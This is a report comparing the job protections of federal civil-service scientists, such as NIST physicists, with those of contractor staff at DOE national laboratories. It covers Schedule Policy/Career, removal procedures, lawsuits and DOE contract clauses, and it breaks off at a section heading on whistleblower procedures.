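# Civil service protection and contractor employment as defenses against the politicization of government scientists

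## Two ways the US government employs its scientists

The United States government employs scientists in two main ways. A civil servant works directly for a federal agency, under the personnel laws in Title 5 of the US Code or a similar statute. A contractor employee works for a company, university or nonprofit that the government pays under a contract, often in a government-owned building. Staff physicists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, are civil servants, while physicists at Argonne National Laboratory are contractor employees. The two groups may do much the same experiments.

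The executive branch has about two million civilian employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*. At the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the national laboratories, the main site contractors' staff outnumber civil servants by about 100,000 to 14,000, according to the department's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025).

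### The civil service

The American civil service grew out of a reaction against patronage. By the time Andrew Jackson won the presidency in 1828, the "spoils system", in which politicians rewarded friends and supporters with government jobs, was in full force, according to the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*. The government grew from about 20,000 employees then to over 130,000 by 1884, and many of the jobs required particular skills. In 1881 a disgruntled job seeker shot and killed President James Garfield, and in January 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act.

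Under the act, applicants for covered posts took open, competitive examinations and served a probationary period. Employees no longer owed anyone political work or contributions, and their superiors could not remove them for refusing. This protection was narrower than the National Archives' summary of the act, which describes a ban on firing or demoting covered employees for political reasons. The act also did not generally require a good reason for dismissal. Congress set up a three-member Civil Service Commission to enforce the rules, with no more than two members from the same party, but the President could remove the commissioners.

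The act also covered only some 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees at first, mostly in Washington offices and in the larger customs houses and post offices, and the number of patronage posts rose from 118,000 in 1883 to 150,000 in 1901, according to a history by Richard D. White cited in Government Executive (2022). Congress let the President direct when departments should bring more posts under the examinations, so presidents have helped set the limits of the merit system from the beginning.

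The present structure dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which abolished the Civil Service Commission and divided its work. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took over writing and overseeing personnel rules, and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) took over employees' appeals. According to the MSPB's *The US Office of Personnel Management in Retrospect*, OPM was meant to advocate the administration's policies while the board stayed independent, with three members from both parties serving fixed, non-renewable seven-year terms. The act also put merit principles into law, as OPM (2018) notes, and listed "prohibited personnel practices", such as retaliation against whistleblowers. A separate Office of Special Counsel (OSC) investigates these practices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

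Protecting civil servants made the system slower and less flexible. Shortly after the reform, government auditors found that people still viewed the system as burdensome, outdated and inflexible, according to *Marking 40 Years with the Civil Service Reform Act* (2018), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

Most civil servants belong to the competitive service, which agencies fill through merit competition open to all applicants. About a third belong to the excepted service, which covers posts, such as government attorney, that Congress, the President or OPM has exempted from competitive examination. After a qualifying period, most excepted employees have the same rights of notice and appeal as competitive employees, so their jobs are usually no less secure. The important exceptions are posts that the government says influence policy, including the roughly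 8,000 career posts that President Trump moved into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, in June 2026. The Senior Executive Service sits above both services and consists of about 6,600 senior managers, most of them career officials.

### Laboratories under contract

Contract employment of government scientists began for reasons that had little to do with protection from politics. The government needed researchers quickly for the Second World War, and most of them worked at universities and companies. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency for military research, signed more than 2,200 research contracts between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in today's money. In doing so it invented the federal research contract, according to LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023). Geiger explains in *Origins of the Federal Research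 Economy* that universities worked on a principle of no loss and no gain, under which the government reimbursed their direct costs and added an allowance for overhead.

The atomic bomb project took this further. The government had neither the physicists nor the manufacturing engineers to build the bomb, so the Army Corps of Engineers managed the project and brought in universities and industrial firms to do the work. In 1943 the University of California agreed to run the laboratory at Los Alamos. According to *History's Coils* (Pelfrey 2018), a history of the university's weapons laboratories, the university's president, Robert Gordon Sproul, knew so little about the laboratory's purpose that he once speculated in public about "a death ray", and he meant to withdraw the university when the war ended. The university is still a partner in running Los Alamos.

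Congress made the Manhattan Project's improvised use of contractors permanent. Davis's *GOCO History in DOE* (GOCO means "government-owned, contractor-operated") describes how the civilian Atomic Energy Commission succeeded the project in 1947 and continued the weapons research that universities had done under contract. Congress intended capable companies and universities, rather than civil servants, to do the actual work. In 1951 the commission compared its relationship with these contractors to an industrial company's relationship with its branch offices. The commission chose the objectives and imposed controls on matters such as security and spending, and the contractor ran the operation. The Department of Energy (DOE) inherited the arrangement in 1977.

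A management and operating contract is a long-term contract under which an outside organization runs a government-owned research, production or testing site for the government. The Department of Energy (DOE) is the only agency that uses these contracts. A laboratory run under one is usually also a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a privately operated body that meets a long-term research need the government cannot meet as well by other means. DOE sponsors 16 of the roughly 40 FFRDCs.

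The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists the recruitment of leading scientists who "likely would not work for a Government laboratory" as the model's first advantage. The department is defending its own system, but its argument fits the history. Arguments based on independence became prominent later. Between 1975 and 1992, when protesters and faculty members were attacking the University of California's role in weapons research, two successive presidents of the university replied that its management ensured intellectual freedom in the laboratories and unbiased advice for Congress and the President.

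The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. Only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is government-operated, as Anderson notes in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*. DOE's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* lists the following operators for the other 16 as of July 7, 2026.

| Laboratory | Contract holder | Organizations behind it |
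|---|---|---|
| Ames | Iowa State University | Iowa State University |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne, LLC | University of Chicago |
| Brookhaven | Brookhaven Science Associates, LLC | Battelle; Research Foundation for the State University of New York (Stony Brook) |
| Fermilab | Fermi Forward Discovery Group, LLC | University of Chicago; Universities Research Association |
| Idaho | Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC | Battelle |
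| Lawrence Berkeley | Regents of the University of California | University of California |
| Lawrence Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | Bechtel National; University of California; Babcock & Wilcox; Amentum |
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security, LLC | Battelle; University of California; Texas A&M University |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly National Renewable Energy Laboratory) | Alliance for Sustainable Energy, LLC | Battelle; MRIGlobal |
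| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle, LLC | University of Tennessee; Battelle |
| Pacific Northwest | Battelle Memorial Institute | Battelle |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | Trustees of Princeton University | Princeton University |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC | Honeywell |
| Savannah River | Battelle Savannah River Alliance, LLC | Battelle |
| SLAC | Stanford University | Stanford University |
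| Thomas Jefferson | SURATech, LLC | Southeastern Universities Research Association; Virginia Tech |

Battelle, a nonprofit research organization based in Ohio, runs or helps run seven of the 16 laboratories. Universities or their affiliates run or help run most of the rest. Sandia is the only laboratory whose operator belongs wholly to an industrial company.

### Two physicists

Suppose two physicists finish their doctorates in the same year and then study superconducting materials, one at NIST and one at Argonne.

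NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, hires the first physicist. In the ordinary competitive process, its staff post the vacancy on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, rate the applicants and choose among the best qualified, following OPM rules. The salary comes from the agency's congressional appropriation. Most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each, but NIST uses its own broader pay bands. NIST managers decide on promotions and can start a dismissal. Once the physicist has completed probation, they must give written notice with reasons, and the physicist can normally appeal to the MSPB. Everyone above the physicist in the chain of command, up through the Secretary of Commerce to the President, works for the government.

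The Argonne physicist applies to UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company under the University of Chicago, and the university's president chairs the company's board. The company employs about 3,800 people at the laboratory and began a new five-year contract on October 1, 2026, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. Its managers hire, promote and dismiss the staff. An internal procedure from Argonne National Laboratory (2019) describes the staff as company employees who work on DOE projects. The company also bargains with unions, as in SEIU Local 73's *Agreement Between UChicago Argonne, LLC and Service Employees International Union Local 73* (2022).

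DOE's laboratory contractors pay their physicists with federal money. DOE lets the contractors write checks on special bank accounts, and the Treasury covers the checks overnight. DOE also monitors the contractors' pension plans and reviews what they pay their executives.

A dispute at Los Alamos showed how much it can matter who employs a laboratory's staff. After a spy scandal broke there in 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wanted the laboratory's director, John Browne, to fire a list of employees that included a former director. Browne refused. Richardson then brought television crews to a breakfast with Browne in Santa Fe and repeated the demand on camera, but Browne refused again. The staff worked for the University of California, and as Pelfrey explains, DOE had no power to fire them.

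DOE did have power over the contract. In 2003, after a further controversy over purchasing at Los Alamos, the department decided to open the contract to competition, which the university had not faced in sixty years of running the laboratory. Pelfrey traces that decision partly to the political forces that the spy case had set in motion. Scientists don't necessarily lose their jobs when the operator changes, since the workforce generally stays at the site. For example, the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) listed Jefferson Science Associates as the contractor at the Thomas Jefferson laboratory in Virginia in its January edition; by July the contractor was SURATech.

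### What "politicization" can mean

People use the word "politicization" for at least four different things, and an arrangement that prevents one may do nothing about another.

The most visible form of politicization is removal, in which government officials dismiss a scientist or force one out because they dislike the scientist's politics or results. A statute restricts such removals at NIST. Argonne's scientists work for a contractor, which would have to agree to remove them.

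The Pendleton examinations were a remedy for the old spoils system of hiring by loyalty. Such hiring can return without any formal change to the merit rules. In May 2025 the White House and OPM told agencies to put four essay questions in announcements for most competitive-service jobs, one of which asks how the applicant would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Managers could use the answers to pick loyalists, though the question does not prove that they do. Contractors recruit outside these rules, but the government can still influence who fills their senior posts. It appointed the first postwar director of Los Alamos without consulting the university.

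Pressure on findings is harder to see, because the scientist may keep the job. An official might rewrite a summary, delay a report, or hint that a different answer would be welcome. The Pendleton Act barred officials from coercing anyone's "political action", but a technical conclusion is not a political action. Job security still helps indirectly, because officials can't as easily threaten a scientist who is hard to fire.

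Neither arrangement offers much protection when the government defunds a field, because both physicists depend on appropriations, and the budgets of the contractor-run laboratories are usually line items in DOE's budget. In the early 1990s Congress ordered DOE to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that a consortium of educational institutions was building under a management and operating contract. The cancellation was not a purge, since elected officials are entitled to decide what research the public funds. A cut becomes politicization only when they make it to punish or silence the people in the field, and their motive is often difficult to establish.

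The main difference is that civil servants have legal rights against the government, while contractor employees are shielded by working for a separate employer. Civil servants rely on the MSPB to enforce their rights, but the President nominates its members and can move posts out of its jurisdiction. Contractor employees rely on their employer's willingness to refuse its main customer, and DOE generally requires that employer to be a company that exists only to run the one laboratory. Browne resisted, but another director might not. The question to test is which of the two scientists fares better under political pressure from officials, and whether the answer is the same for removal, hiring, findings and funding.

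## What civil service law protects and what Schedule Policy/Career removes

The NIST physicist's job security comes from the Lloyd-LaFollette Act of 1912, which allowed agencies to remove covered employees only for cause. The act also required written notice of the reasons and a chance to respond, according to Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the lawsuits against Schedule Policy/Career. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 set out the current procedures in two chapters of Title 5. Agencies use Chapter 75 mainly for misconduct and Chapter 43 for poor performance.

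### How an agency removes a tenured scientist

Suppose a NIST manager accuses the physicist, who has completed probation, of misconduct. Chapter 75 allows removal only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and the agency must follow a set procedure.

1. The agency gives the physicist written notice, normally at least 30 days before the removal would take effect, and states its specific reasons.
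2. The physicist has at least seven days to reply, orally and in writing, and may submit evidence and use a lawyer.
3. The agency issues a written decision, again with specific reasons.
4. The physicist can appeal to the MSPB, normally within 30 days. An administrative judge holds a hearing if the physicist wants one, and the agency must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Either side can ask the board's members to review the judge's decision, and the physicist can then go to a federal appeals court.

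The removal takes effect before the appeal begins, so the physicist goes without a salary while the case continues. An employee who wins usually returns to the job with back pay.

If the complaint is poor work, the agency can use Chapter 43 instead. It must first tell the physicist the job's critical elements and performance standards, then allow time to improve. It can propose removal only after that, and it must give 30 days' notice and specific examples of unacceptable work. The removal is easier to defend on appeal than one for misconduct, because the agency needs only "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept even if others would disagree, and the board can't reduce the penalty.

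Chapter 75 also covers demotions, pay cuts and suspensions of more than 14 days. It doesn't cover many of the things a manager might do to a scientist whose results are unwelcome, such as taking the scientist off a project, holding back a paper or ordering a transfer at the same grade. To fight those measures, a scientist has to rely on the list of prohibited personnel practices in Section 2302 of Title 5, which bars officials from discriminating over political affiliation, coercing political activity or retaliating against whistleblowers. Since 2012 the whistleblower provisions have protected employees who disclose censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the censorship breaks the law or causes serious harm, such as a danger to public health.

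After an investigation, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to reverse the agency's action. Whistleblowers can also go to the board themselves if the OSC closes the case or has not acted within 120 days. This gives scientists some legal protection against pressure on their findings, but they have to show retaliation or another prohibited practice, whereas in a removal case the agency has to justify the removal.

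### Probation, layoffs and at-will posts

Probationary employees have almost none of these protections. Chapter 75 generally doesn't apply until probation ends, so an agency can dismiss a newly hired physicist with a short letter and no opportunity to reply. In April 2025 President Trump also reversed the default, so the appointment now ends unless the agency certifies that keeping the employee would serve the public interest. Probationary employees can still complain to the OSC about retaliation.

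The mass dismissals of probationary employees in early 2025 showed that a later court victory may do little for people who have been fired. OPM had directed other agencies to fire them, and in September 2025 the U.S. District Court for Northern California ruled that the directive was unlawful because OPM had usurped those agencies' authority. The court had earlier ordered six agencies to reinstate people, but the Supreme Court suspended that order. The final judgment gave the employees corrected personnel files and letters, according to a list of cases kept by the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), one of the unions that sued. A federal appeals court heard the government's appeal in August 2026 and had not ruled by early October.

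An agency can use a reduction in force to lay off employees who have done nothing wrong, but it needs a reason such as a shortage of money or a reorganization, and must normally give 60 days' written notice. It then ranks people who do similar jobs, and the law requires it to consider their type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. These rules make it hard to single out one physicist among many. They give less protection when officials abolish the physicist's whole program, because there may be nobody left to rank the physicist against. Employees have long been able to appeal to the MSPB by arguing that the agency had no genuine reason or broke the ranking rules, but in February 2026 OPM proposed to hear layoff appeals itself.

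More than 140 former employees sued that same month, alleging that the administration had disguised ideological firings as layoffs, according to Law360's *Mullady et al v Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Courts have stopped some layoffs before they took effect. A judge paused layoffs in May 2025, and AFGE reports that agencies never carried out most of them, even though the Supreme Court later suspended the judge's order.

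Under Schedule Policy/Career, experienced employees lose the procedures they gained at the end of probation. Chapter 75 excludes posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from its protections. Chapter 43 has no such exclusion but lets OPM create one, which OPM did in its February 2026 rule, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The statutory ban on prohibited personnel practices also excludes these posts, using the same phrase, so employees in them lose the OSC's protection. Agencies must instead write their own rules against such practices and enforce them internally.

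| | Tenured employee | Probationary employee | Employee in a layoff | Schedule Policy/Career employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the agency must have | Misconduct, poor performance or other cause | Very little | Lack of funds or work, reorganization | None, though some reasons remain illegal |
| Advance notice required by statute | Usually 30 days | Usually none | Usually 60 days | None |
| Right to reply before the decision | Yes | Usually no | No | No |
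| Appeal outside the agency | MSPB, then a court | Very limited | Limited to the reason and the ranking rules | No MSPB appeal |
| OSC protection against retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Executive Order 14410, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), denies severance pay to a dismissed Schedule Policy/Career employee if the agency's written notice gives poor performance or misconduct as the reason. The employee has no right to make the agency prove that reason before the MSPB.

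### From Schedule F to Executive Order 14410

President Trump created the category as Schedule F in Executive Order 13957 of October 21, 2020, about two weeks before the presidential election. Until then, the statutory phrase had applied in practice to political appointees, who numbered about 4,000 in a workforce of 2.3 million at the start of the second Trump administration. Many belonged to Schedule C, which President Eisenhower set up in 1953 to separate their posts from the career service. Schedule F applied the phrase to career employees, who normally stay when a new president takes office. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that few agencies had sent OPM lists of posts before President Biden revoked the order in January 2021.

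In April 2024 OPM tried to make Schedule F harder to revive by issuing a rule that guaranteed employees an MSPB appeal if an agency reclassified them against their will. Such a rule can slow a new administration but can't stop it, because OPM can rescind its own regulations.

Trump reinstated the 2020 order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14171, and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. OPM proposed a new rule that April, received more than 40,000 comments, 94% of them opposed, and published the final version on February 6, 2026. The rule rescinded the 2024 appeal right and took effect on March 9, according to the physics organization AIP. Under the rule, the President decides which posts to move into the category. Agency heads petition OPM's director, who makes recommendations to the White House.

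The President made the first transfers on June 3, 2026, in Executive Order 14410. Agencies had seven days to tell the people affected. On June 8, OPM sent agencies further guidance, including a sample termination notice.

In July 2025 Trump also created Schedule G, a category for political appointees in non-career posts that make or advocate policy, whereas Schedule C covers "confidential or policy-determining" posts. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the administration had hired people under Schedule G, although OPM had not yet set it up in regulation. OPM replied that an executive order had established the category and that OPM had issued guidance. Schedule G does not reduce career scientists' own rights, but it gives an administration another way to place appointees above career staff.

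### Which posts the order covers

The order transferred about 8,000 employees, far fewer than the 50,000 that OPM first estimated. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told reporters that 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule. Bednar built a dataset from the order's 229-page appendix and counted over 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. The number of employees is higher because several people can hold the same position.

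The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce transferred the most positions. The share of staff affected varied much more than the number. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget agency, transferred 137 positions from a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture transferred 81 from a workforce of over 74,000. Most of the job titles are for managers, policy and budget analysts, lawyers and personnel officials. Bednar concludes that the list has more to do with how agencies run internally than with the policy decisions the statutory phrase describes.

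The appendix also includes scientists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) transferred epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians. *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists* (Vergano, 2026) leads with this group. The appendix doesn't show what policy work, if any, these people do. The Department of Agriculture's entries in the Federal Register include an agricultural biotechnology adviser, a supervisory nutritionist and several economists. The entries for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, include policy analysts, congressional liaison staff and budget managers rather than meteorologists.

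The appendix lists four NIST positions under three job titles: senior policy advisor, supervisory policy advisor and supervisory senior policy advisor. It lists no NIST physicists, chemists or computer scientists. No NIST entry names the government's AI evaluation center, but one of the four positions could belong to it, because the appendix does not break NIST down into offices. Some AI managers at other agencies lost their protections, including the chief data and AI officer of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets.

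DOE is not among the five departments with the most transfers. At DOE, the order can apply only to federal staff, such as the officials who oversee the laboratory contracts, and not to Argonne's physicists, who do not hold federal positions.

For now, the NIST physicist keeps the protections of Chapters 43 and 75, while some of the people who advise NIST's leaders on policy have lost them. The boundary between the two groups is not very firm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration interprets the statutory phrase to cover employees who view or circulate draft regulations, guidance and other unpublished policy proposals. Many senior scientists at regulatory or standards agencies do this at some point, and the February rule doesn't define the phrase more narrowly.

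### Accountability and loyalty

The government defends the schedule by arguing that voters choose a President to carry out a program, and that the President depends on officials who can delay or weaken it. The order therefore describes the power to remove these officials as essential to democratic self-government. OPM adds a constitutional argument, based on the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, that Congress has little power to limit the President's ability to remove officials who exercise substantial authority.

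The government's practical argument is that managers can't get rid of bad employees. "It's almost impossible to fire a federal employee, even in cases of serious misconduct," White House adviser James Sherk told Trump at the signing ceremony, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form*. The order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a seriously underperforming employee. Two-thirds of senior executives report that their agencies rarely or never dismiss or reassign underperforming managers.

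The figures point to a real problem, but they only weakly support this remedy. They record managers' beliefs about whether they could remove someone, and a manager who has never tried may overestimate the difficulty. The two figures from supervisors also concern subordinates in general, most of whom the schedule does not affect. The figure about underperforming managers is more relevant, because many of the reclassified posts are managerial. Even so, Congress could deal with slow removals without abolishing the appeal. It could shorten the appeal process or lower the standard of proof, as it did for poor performance in Chapter 43.

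OPM denies that the schedule is a return to patronage. Its rule bans loyalty tests and political discrimination, and OPM says the posts "remain career-based and filled on merit". Under Executive Order 14171, employees in these posts don't have to support the President personally or politically, but they must implement the administration's policies to the best of their ability and can be dismissed for failing to do so.

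Critics doubt both the intention and the safeguard. On intention, Protect Democracy quotes J.D. Vance, who said he would advise Trump to fire "every single midlevel bureaucrat" and "replace them with our people". It also quotes Kupor, who said after the June order that people in the reclassified posts could "be removed effectively at will". Kupor's remark accurately describes the legal effect. Vance's remark is better evidence of motive, though he made it before becoming Vice President and it doesn't show why any particular person was later dismissed.

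The safeguard's weakness is easier to show because it follows from the rules. Suppose a CDC epidemiologist in a reclassified post reports that a political appointee suppressed data on an outbreak, and is then fired. A tenured colleague could complain to the OSC and appeal to the MSPB, but the epidemiologist has to complain to the agency, whose head may have approved the dismissal and oversees the officials who examine the complaint. The June order also contains the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so an employee who believes the agency applied a loyalty test can't sue to enforce the order's promise of merit.

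Some legal protection remains. Discrimination laws still apply, and in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) the Supreme Court held that governments generally can't dismiss employees for belonging to the wrong party. But the Court made an exception for policymaking posts, and the order describes every post in its appendix as having a policy or confidential character.

OPM's conduct in hiring is another reason to be cautious about its assurances. Its May 2025 essay question about the President's executive orders applied well beyond Schedule Policy/Career. In September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the question probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it for federal jobs at GS-5 and above, according to AFGE. OPM replaced the question and told agencies to disregard answers to the old one only after this lawsuit, which the plaintiffs were able to bring because they had access to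 a court.

### The lawsuits

Three lawsuits directly challenge the schedule, and none had led to a ruling on its legality by the autumn of 2026. The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and an association of active and retired federal employees brought the most advanced case. In August, the government asked the court in Washington to dismiss it, and the parties were still filing papers in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. Seven affected members gave statements and asked the court to let them use pseudonyms, which the government opposed.

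The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents staff in 37 agencies and departments, has a separate case in Washington. The government moved to dismiss it on October 7 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*). In Maryland, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked in March to file a new complaint together with AFGE and other unions (Democracy Forward, 2026). The Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* showed no decision on that request by mid-October.

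Much of the argument is about the meaning of the phrase "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The plaintiffs say it is a term of art for political appointees, and that Congress adopted it in 1978 with Eisenhower's distinction in mind. The Senate committee behind the 1978 act wrote that "a manager has no right to hire political bed fellows". The government has a reasonable answer, since Chapter 75 lets the President determine which posts have this character and doesn't mention political appointees. But presidents of both parties had used the exclusion for appointees for decades, which supports the plaintiffs' reading.

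The plaintiffs also argue that the June order violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process. Employees whom an agency can remove only for cause have a property interest in their jobs, and the order took away that protection without notice or a hearing. The Congressional Research Service considers this property interest less clear if the courts uphold the schedule.

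The rule is harder to challenge because it leaves the transfers to the President. In the 1980s, a federal appeals court struck down an OPM reclassification in *NTEU v. Horner* because OPM had not justified it properly. Federal law lets plaintiffs challenge poorly reasoned agency decisions, but courts have held that the President is not an agency under that law, so the transfers may be beyond that kind of review.

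Bednar suspects that the administration kept the first list short and senior to win a favorable ruling, and would then extend the schedule to posts less connected to policy. This is speculation about motive, but the administration has since looked for more posts. In July officials were working with every agency to expand the list, according to three people who spoke to NOTUS for *Trump Officials Have Told Agencies to Find More Workers to Make At-Will*. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the department was widening its own search a month later. The search extended to GS-13 and GS-14 employees, according to FEDmanager's *State Department Expands Schedule Policy/Career Push as Other Agencies Could Follow*. Many experienced federal scientists work at those grades.

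Job advertisements support the same conclusion. The Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* (2026) found 137 postings by August 12 that said the person hired would or might be in Schedule Policy/Career. The Partnership, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, used postings because the government has published so little information. Government Executive's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026) described agencies as preparing for a second round of conversions. Wagner's *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (2026) reported that more than 50 Democratic lawmakers had asked in July for details of the first round.

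### The appeals board and Congress

Employees outside the schedule can still appeal to the MSPB, but the board is less independent than Congress intended. By statute the President can remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed one member, Cathy Harris, in February 2025 without alleging any of these. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand in May while the case continued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in December. From April to October 2025 the board had too few members to decide appeals, although its administrative judges kept hearing cases. Trump also dismissed the head of the OSC, Hampton Dellinger, who dropped his legal challenge after an appeals court allowed the removal.

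Under the December ruling, a President can dismiss members of the board that decides whether the President's agencies have fired someone lawfully. The risk that the board will side with the government is greatest in the few cases a White House cares about, which could easily include the firing of a scientist whose findings have embarrassed the administration. The board won't necessarily favor the government in an ordinary misconduct case. Federal courts can still review the board's decisions, but only after the scientist has been out of the job for months or years.

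OPM has also begun to take over some of the board's work. Under a new rule on "suitability", the government's term for fitness for federal employment, OPM can declare a current employee unsuitable, order their removal and then hear the appeal itself. AFGE and three other unions sued in August 2026 to overturn the rule, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 4. The rule could matter more to the NIST physicist than Schedule Policy/Career does, because it applies whether or not a post influences policy.

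Under many union contracts, employees could challenge a removal before an outside arbitrator instead of the MSPB. But Trump has issued an order excluding staff at more than 40 departments and agencies from federal collective bargaining protections. A court blocked the order in June 2025, but an appeals court later lifted the block, and the case continues.

Congress could settle most of these questions by statute. The Saving the Civil Service Act, introduced in both chambers (H.R. 492 and S. 134), would limit the executive branch's power to reclassify posts. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, a co-sponsor, was among the Democrats who promised to fight the February rule, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). The Congressional Research Service lists other options, such as defining the disputed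 phrase, forbidding agencies to spend money on reclassification, or writing either the 2024 or the 2026 rule into law. Unlike the 2024 rule, a statute would bind later presidents. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

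## What protects a scientist employed by a laboratory contractor

Schedule Policy/Career covers only federal positions, so it does not apply to the Argonne physicist, and neither do most other rules in Title 5. OpenJurist's *5 USC 2105* defines an employee as someone who was appointed to the civil service by a federal official, performs a federal function under legal authority, and is supervised by a federal official. UChicago Argonne hires and supervises the physicist, who therefore fails at least two of these tests.

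The test for appointment to the civil service is strict. In 1968 the Navy formed a unit and hired people under contract to work in it. According to Justia, the officers who hired them considered them federal employees but did not believe they were appointing anyone to the civil service. When the workers later claimed federal retirement credit, OPM refused. The MSPB ruled in the workers' favor, but a federal appeals court reversed the board in *Horner v. Acosta* (1986). The definition at issue in that case also keeps laboratory contractors' staff out of the civil service.

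Federal hiring freezes don't bind contractors either. The freeze of January 20, 2025 applied to federal civilian employees, as NAFSA's *Presidential Memorandum of January 20, 2025* explains, and agencies could not fill posts vacant at noon that day. Argonne could keep hiring as long as it had the money. But the White House's *Hiring Freeze* (2025) prohibited agencies from contracting outside the government to circumvent the freeze, and its *Ensuring Accountability and Prioritizing Public Safety in Federal Hiring* (2025) repeated the prohibition that July.

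In a layoff, Argonne does not have to follow the federal ranking rules. The physicist also has no appeal to the MSPB, no recourse to the OSC, and no statutory right to 30 days' notice and a reply before dismissal. Many contractor employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Their formal rights are closer to those of a Schedule Policy/Career employee than to those of a tenured physicist at NIST, although company managers, rather than federal officials, decide whether to dismiss them.

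### What the contractor decides and what DOE approves

The Department of Energy (DOE) and each contractor agree on personnel terms in an appendix to the contract. DOE issued a model appendix, *Advance Understanding on Human Resources*, when it invited bids to run the Thomas Jefferson laboratory. The parties were to complete it during the handover, so the signed version may differ. The model requires the contractor to "select, manage, and direct its workforce" generally in line with its private practices. DOE acts through its contracting officer, who administers the contract.

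| Matter | What the contractor decides alone | What DOE must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Individual staff | Whom to hire, discipline and dismiss | Nothing in ordinary cases |
| Involuntary layoffs | Those affecting fewer than 100 people, under policies DOE has approved | Those affecting 100 people or more |
| Voluntary departures | Most programs, with notice to DOE if they affect 100 people or more | Programs outside standard limits, such as those with enhanced severance |
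| Personnel policies | Changes that don't raise costs | Changes that raise costs |
| Furloughs and salary cuts across the parent company | Nothing | Whether they apply to laboratory staff |
| Settlements with staff | Up to $25,000 | Above $25,000 |

Most of these approvals are about money. Even in a large layoff, DOE reviews the contractor's plan, but the contractor chooses whom to lay off. The contractor must submit the plan at least ten business days before telling staff, analyze whether the cuts fall disproportionately on particular groups, and defend its choices if anyone sues. A layoff that closes one small research group needs no approval from DOE. This keeps officials out of the decision, but it also means nobody outside the company has to check it in advance.

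DOE has a more direct power over individuals. *Clause I.120* of Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract makes the contractor responsible for disciplining its own staff. But DOE's contracting officer can, with the Secretary of Energy's approval, order the contractor to take someone off the contract if the contractor has failed to do so. This applies to anyone DOE considers incompetent, careless or insubordinate, or whose continued work it considers "inimical to the Department's mission". The clause does not provide for a hearing. In theory the person could stay with the company, but a company that exists only to run one laboratory has no other work to offer.

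The wording is broad enough that a Secretary could try to use it against a scientist who publicly disputes the department's policy. John Browne was able to refuse when Bill Richardson demanded dismissals at Los Alamos. Under the Brookhaven clause, a director who refused might only delay the removal, although the Secretary would have to approve the order personally instead of relying on a hint.

The clause also lets DOE order the removal of the contractor's most senior manager for "serious contract performance deficiencies". Refusing to carry out a political dismissal is not obviously such a deficiency, but a director might worry that DOE would cite a different one. The clause probably isn't unique to Brookhaven, because DOE told contracting officers to add its standard version to existing management and operating contracts. DOE also told them to add a clause on key personnel, the senior managers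 named in a contract, whom a contractor generally can't replace without DOE's consent.

### Two whistleblower procedures

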